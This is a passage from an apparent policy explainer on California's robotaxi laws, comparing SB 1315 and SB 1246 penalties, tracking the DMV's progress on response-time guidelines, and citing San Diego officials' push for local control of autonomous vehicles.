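Under SB 1315, the Attorney General, a district attorney or a city attorney could have sought up to $25,000 for each violation from a carmaker that stopped drivers from turning off their driver assistance. That is two and a half times what a robotaxi company risks if its car blocks an ambulance for an hour.

### Since the signing

By early December 2026, there were no reports that the DMV had published a draft of the response-time guidelines or scheduled a workshop on them. The DMV was not yet late, since it had almost 19 months left. The April 2026 regulations took 20 months from first draft to approval, though the guidelines should be much shorter. If the guidelines need the full rulemaking procedure, the DMV would be wise to start in 2027.

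Cost is unlikely to delay the regulations. In the spring, the Senate Appropriations Committee estimated that the DMV would have a one-time cost of about $115,000 to write regulations for the March version of SB 1246, which would have required more regulations.

To use the penalty, cities will also need a record of when an official asked for a technician, which car the request was for, and when that car moved. SFCTA planned to brief its board on the new law on November 10.

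Murga (2026), in *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues*, reported on November 18, after SB 1246 was signed, that San Diego transportation officials still wanted more say over how autonomous vehicles operate. They cited the freeway ban on Waymo and an incident at a trolley station. If a robotaxi blocks a trolley when there is no emergency or police operation, SB 1246 offers a city only the $5,000 penalty, which applies if the company failed to send a technician immediately.
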